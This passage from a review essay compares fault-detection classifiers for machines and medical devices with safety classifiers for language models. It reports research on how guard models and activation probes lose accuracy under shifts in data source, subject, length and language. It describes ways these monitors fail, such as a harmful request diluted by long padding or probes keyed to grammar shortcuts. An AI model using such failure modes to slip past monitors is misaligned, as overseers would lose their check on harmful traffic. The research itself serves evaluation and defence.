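Most of the damage in bearing datasets is artificial. In the CWRU experiments, researchers burned small pits into the bearings with electric sparks. The Paderborn dataset contains both artificial damage and damage from long use, and its creators found that classifiers trained on artificial damage did poorly on natural damage. Vieira and colleagues left out the artificially damaged bearings for that reason. This is the closest equivalent in real machines to training a classifier on injected faults and then using it on natural ones, and it suggests that scores on injected faults poorly predict performance on natural faults.

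There is very little published evidence on fault classifiers in industrial use. In *Technical Language Supervision for Intelligent Fault Diagnosis in Process Industry*, Löwenmark, Taal and colleagues (2021) reported that supervised classifiers were not widely used there, and found no published study that had transferred a classifier to data from such plants. In *Agent-based Condition Monitoring Assistance with Multimodal Industrial Database Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Löwenmark, Strömbergsson and colleagues (2025) still knew of no public industrial dataset with reliable labels for how faults develop.

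Plants mainly use systems based on expert rules. These calculate quantities such as the strength of vibration at a bearing's impact frequencies and compare them with limits that analysts set by hand. According to the 2021 paper, which drew on two large paper mills in northern Sweden, each analyst handles about 5,000 alarms a year, of which at most 20% point to a damaged component. The rest come from temporary or lasting problems with the signal. The 2025 paper, based on interviews with analysts at two Swedish process companies and an equipment supplier, reports a similar figure and that the systems miss few faults. These are estimates from a handful of companies, and the two papers may well describe the same plants.

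Expert rules can therefore produce mostly false alarms in practice. The rarity of faults could explain much of this. If one case in 400 is a fault, a monitor that catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy cases will still have about 80% of its alarms be false. But many of the false alarms come from bad cables and sensors, which the main pancreas experiment left out.

Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, added the same kinds of simulated attack to data from a simulated chemical process and from a real sodium facility, and trained 11 detectors on normal operation of each. Detection rates on the simulator did not hold for the real facility, but detectors that ranked high on one tended to rank high on the other. If the same is true of insulin pumps, the finding that rules lost less than classifiers is more likely to hold outside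 the simulator than the figure of 48.9%.

Existing recordings could test part of this. A developer could train a classifier on simulations with injected faults, run it over the trial's 30,240 days of ordinary treatment, and count the false alarms and the missed episodes of high or low glucose. That would repeat the change from faulty to fault-free data with real patients. The opposite test, from fault-free training to real faults, needs recordings of faults whose start and consequences are known. Few such recordings exist, partly because operators replace worn parts before they fail.

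## Tests of safety classifiers for language models

A safety classifier for a language model labels a user's request, or the model's answer, as harmful or harmless. The operator can then block the exchange or refer it to a person. One common type is the guard model, a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples. Another is the probe, a far smaller classifier that uses the main model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for every token (a word or part of a word). The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. SAFE, the robot failure detector, works in a similar way. Running a probe takes very little extra computation because the main model computes its activations anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that a probe needs about a millionth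 of the computation of a medium-sized language model doing the same job.

### Harm as a judgement

Like the pancreas classifiers, guard models and probes learn from labelled examples, and harmful cases are usually much more common in those examples than in ordinary use. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky and judged 2.7% unsafe. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes on a collection in which 47% of the examples were malicious. Use also changes over time, as people bring new topics, write in other languages or paste in longer documents.

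Most of the tests below apply a classifier trained on one collection with many harmful examples to another such collection. A few apply it to mostly harmless traffic, which is the closest equivalent to going from faulty to fault-free data. None applies a classifier trained only on harmless data to data that includes harmful examples.

Safety labels differ in meaning from the labels used for machines. A pancreas monitor predicts a glucose level, and the recording later shows whether the patient reached it. Usually no later measurement shows whether a request was harmful, so the label is a person's judgement under some policy. Majumdar and colleagues had two people label each post under Bluesky's rules. The labellers agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But when two language models disagreed about a post and two of the researchers judged which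 decision was better, kappa was only 0.27.

Policies also differ between platforms. Bluesky's is about 3,000 words long and Meta's about 26,000. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that a policy change can add new labels or move the boundary of an old one. Either change is concept shift caused by a decision, whereas no decision can move a physiological threshold such as the glucose level at which a patient has a seizure.

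Some users also try deliberately to evade these classifiers, which is a separate problem from ordinary shift and can lower accuracy further.

### New sources of data

Fomin used 18 public datasets, with 105,000 examples in total, to measure how much a probe's test performance depends on training with data from the same source. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time, the area fell to 0.912. This means the chance that the probe ranks a random harmless example above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the area fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

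Many of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless examples, so a probe could get the label right just by recognising the dataset. But the gap was still 12.5 points among datasets that contained both kinds. Reweighting the examples and balancing the classes did not close it. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) adds that the dataset-specific features Fomin identified do not account for the gap, so its cause remains partly unexplained.

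Training on a single source of harmful examples can lead to much larger losses. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven language models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, an instruction dataset, and the harmful ones from one of two others. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models.

| Harmful training data | Same sources, new examples | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
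|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99–100% | 79–88% | 11–31% | 12–43% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99% | 89–95% | 0–8% | 0–15% |

On the two harmful test sets, accuracy equals recall, so the probes missed at least 57% of harmful requests and in one case all of them. They falsely flagged 5% to 21% of the harmless requests.

One likely reason is that a probe trained on Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions can separate the two sets by grammar, treating questions as harmful and instructions as harmless. Such a probe would label nearly any instruction harmless, which fits the second row, where the probes did better on harmless instructions and worse on harmful ones. Wang and colleagues found direct evidence of such shortcuts. They rewrote harmful requests with the same grammar but innocent content, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a bomb. Their probes labelled 63% to 92% of these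 innocent sentences harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy on the sentences they retested rose to between 83% and 100%.

The probes of McKenzie and colleagues transferred much better. They detected "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do serious damage, and were trained on examples written by GPT-4o. The researchers asked GPT-4o for varied tones, lengths and languages, and removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could sort. On six outside datasets, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots, the average ROC area was above 0.91. Since the area cannot exceed 1, the shift lowered it by less than 0.09 on average.

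This test was easier because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, which kept the definition of high stakes the same, and because the researchers dropped ambiguous cases from both. Even so, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. A classifier can therefore have a good ROC area but poor recall at the low false-alarm rate an operator needs when most traffic is harmless. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from deployment improved the probes, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model.

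A change of subject can hurt a classifier more than a change of source. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) trained probes on four datasets about compliance with rules in fields such as finance and law, then tested them on seven general safety datasets. The average area under the ROC curve was 0.55, barely above chance. Probes trained on the safety datasets and tested on the compliance datasets averaged 0.48. They reached 0.78 on one broad compliance dataset but only about 0.3 on finance and law, where they tended to rank violations as safer than acceptable text.

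A developer who tests only on familiar data may choose the wrong classifier. *Baszta* (2026) reports two changes to the training of a Polish safety classifier. Both raised the average F1 across harm categories on familiar data but lowered it on unfamiliar data.

David and Fomin found a partial remedy that adds little computation. They appended a short instruction to the user's text, asking the main model to classify it, and applied the probe to the activations at the end of that instruction. On held-out datasets, this raised the area under the ROC curve by an average of 3.8 points for Llama and 3.2 for Gemma, but only 0.6 for Qwen, which already scored highly. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign".

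### Longer inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found a severe loss of accuracy when they applied probes trained on short texts to very long ones. The probes were trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The short harmful requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded requests with computer code, and the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

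| Classifier | Harmful requests missed, short inputs | Harmful requests missed, long inputs | False alarms, long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring window of tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
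| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a prompt | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

The linear probe fails for a simple reason. Its score is

score = (1/n) × Σ w · x(j)

where n is the number of tokens, x(j) holds the activations for token j, and w holds the learned weights. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but it still averages over the entire input.

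Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but creates the opposite problem, because a long text offers many more chances for some harmless token to score highly. The probe in the fifth row gave false alarms on about 1% of short, ordinary inputs and 82% of long ones. The version that Kramár and colleagues chose for further tests computes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. Without any training on long inputs, it did nearly as well as the attention probe trained on them. Training that attention probe cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs.

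This remedy resembles the expert knowledge in the pancreas rules, because a person decided in advance that a short harmful passage should count no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. It helped less with long conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges gradually. The same probe missed 26% of those even though its training data included similar conversations, so the errors were not due only to unfamiliar inputs.

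Guard models have the same problem at much shorter lengths. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 of them on unsafe text padded with harmless text. WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labelled examples, detected 86% of the unsafe inputs at about 250 tokens, 14% at 4,000 and 0.1% at 32,000. This was not just a shift toward labelling inputs safe, because WildGuard also became less accurate on safe inputs, and about 40% of its outputs at the longest length tested were invalid. *LongGuard* attributes the losses partly to the smaller share of unsafe text in longer inputs and partly to length itself.

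### Classifiers that read a policy

In the same test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b fell only from 84% to 69%. This model belongs to a third type, which receives a written policy together with the text, so an operator can change the rules without retraining. It works through the policy step by step and then gives a label. Like the pancreas rules with learned thresholds, it uses criteria written by people, but a large neural network has to interpret them. OpenAI also trained it for this task, so it still depends on training data.

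OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal test that counted an answer as correct only if the model labelled a text correctly under several policies at once. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models from which OpenAI built them. OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform these models. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends them for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier for each risk.

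The smaller model and Qwen3Guard, a label-trained guard model with 8 billion parameters, ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks. *BELLS-O* (2026) used 100 harmful exchanges in each of 11 general categories. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) used conversations that either followed or broke a set of five to eight rules. GPT-5 wrote each set for a particular situation, starting from questions by experts in six African countries.

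| Test | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|
| General categories, harmful exchanges caught (average) | 94.9% | 89.0% |
| Specific rules, all in English, F1 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Rules in English, conversation in an African language, F1 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Both in an African language, F1 | 0.42 | 0.78 |

In BELLS-O, the label-trained model outperformed the policy reader in 10 of the 11 categories, by as much as 19 points for sexual content. Part of this lead may come from its "strict" setting, which counts borderline cases as unsafe and so probably raises more false alarms. On the specific rules, it was far behind even in English, because it applied its own fixed categories to conversations whose labels depended on other rules. Its lead over the policy reader therefore depends on its categories matching the task.

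Reading a policy gave much less protection against a change of language. When both the rules and the conversation were in an African language, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard lost 20% of its F1. The larger one lost 45%, falling from 0.95 to 0.52, which is close to what the pancreas classifiers lost. If half the conversations broke the rules and F1 counts those as the positive cases, a classifier that flagged every conversation would have scored 0.67. Among the models trained on labels, Llama Guard 3 lost 25%, while PolyGuard, which its developers trained on many languages, rose slightly from 0.58 to 0.61.

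Some of these losses may come from translation errors, since Abdullahi and colleagues used Google Translate and had native speakers check only a sample in four languages. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 0.81 when the policy stayed in English, so most of its loss came from translating the policy. An operator could avoid that part of the loss by keeping the policy in English, although DynaGuard, another classifier that reads a policy, did better with a translated one.

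Giving a policy to a classifier that learned fixed categories helps only a little. On the random Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 under its own categories and 0.24 when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy. Llama 4 Scout, the general model it was made from, had 0.44 with the same policy. Llama Guard 4 is much smaller, which may explain part of the difference. Only about 27 of the 1,000 posts were unsafe, so small differences in these scores mean little. On a separate set of posts in which the annotators found nothing unsafe, Bluesky's policy cut the share that Llama Guard 4 flagged from 15% to 4%.

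*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a small model, trained on 54.1 million examples, that receives its criteria as a question each time it is used. The paper reports an F1 of 0.91 on a test with detailed categories. On Bluesky, Majumdar and colleagues found that the model caught 96% of the unsafe posts in a random sample but flagged 34% of all posts in it, so only 7% of its alarms were right. Its F1 there was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for the general model it came from. A classifier that accepts new criteria can therefore still apply them too strictly.

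A small model can still be competitive if it is trained on the kind of data it will classify. *AgentDoG* (2026) tested classifiers on records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks with software tools. Guard models trained mainly on short chats did worse than general models, and one of them, ShieldGemma, had a recall below 10%. AgentDoG's own guard model, which has 4 billion parameters and was built for such records, had an F1 of 0.927 on one benchmark, compared with 0.918 for GPT-5.2 and 0.953 for Gemini 3 Flash.

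In practice, cost often determines the choice of classifier, because a policy reader has to process every text with a large model. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select the content that its internal policy reader examines. Kramár and colleagues similarly used a probe to classify the clear cases and sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty. At another setting, it still had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the larger model can correct only the cases it receives, so it can't catch a harmful request that a long document has diluted until the probe confidently classifies it as safe.
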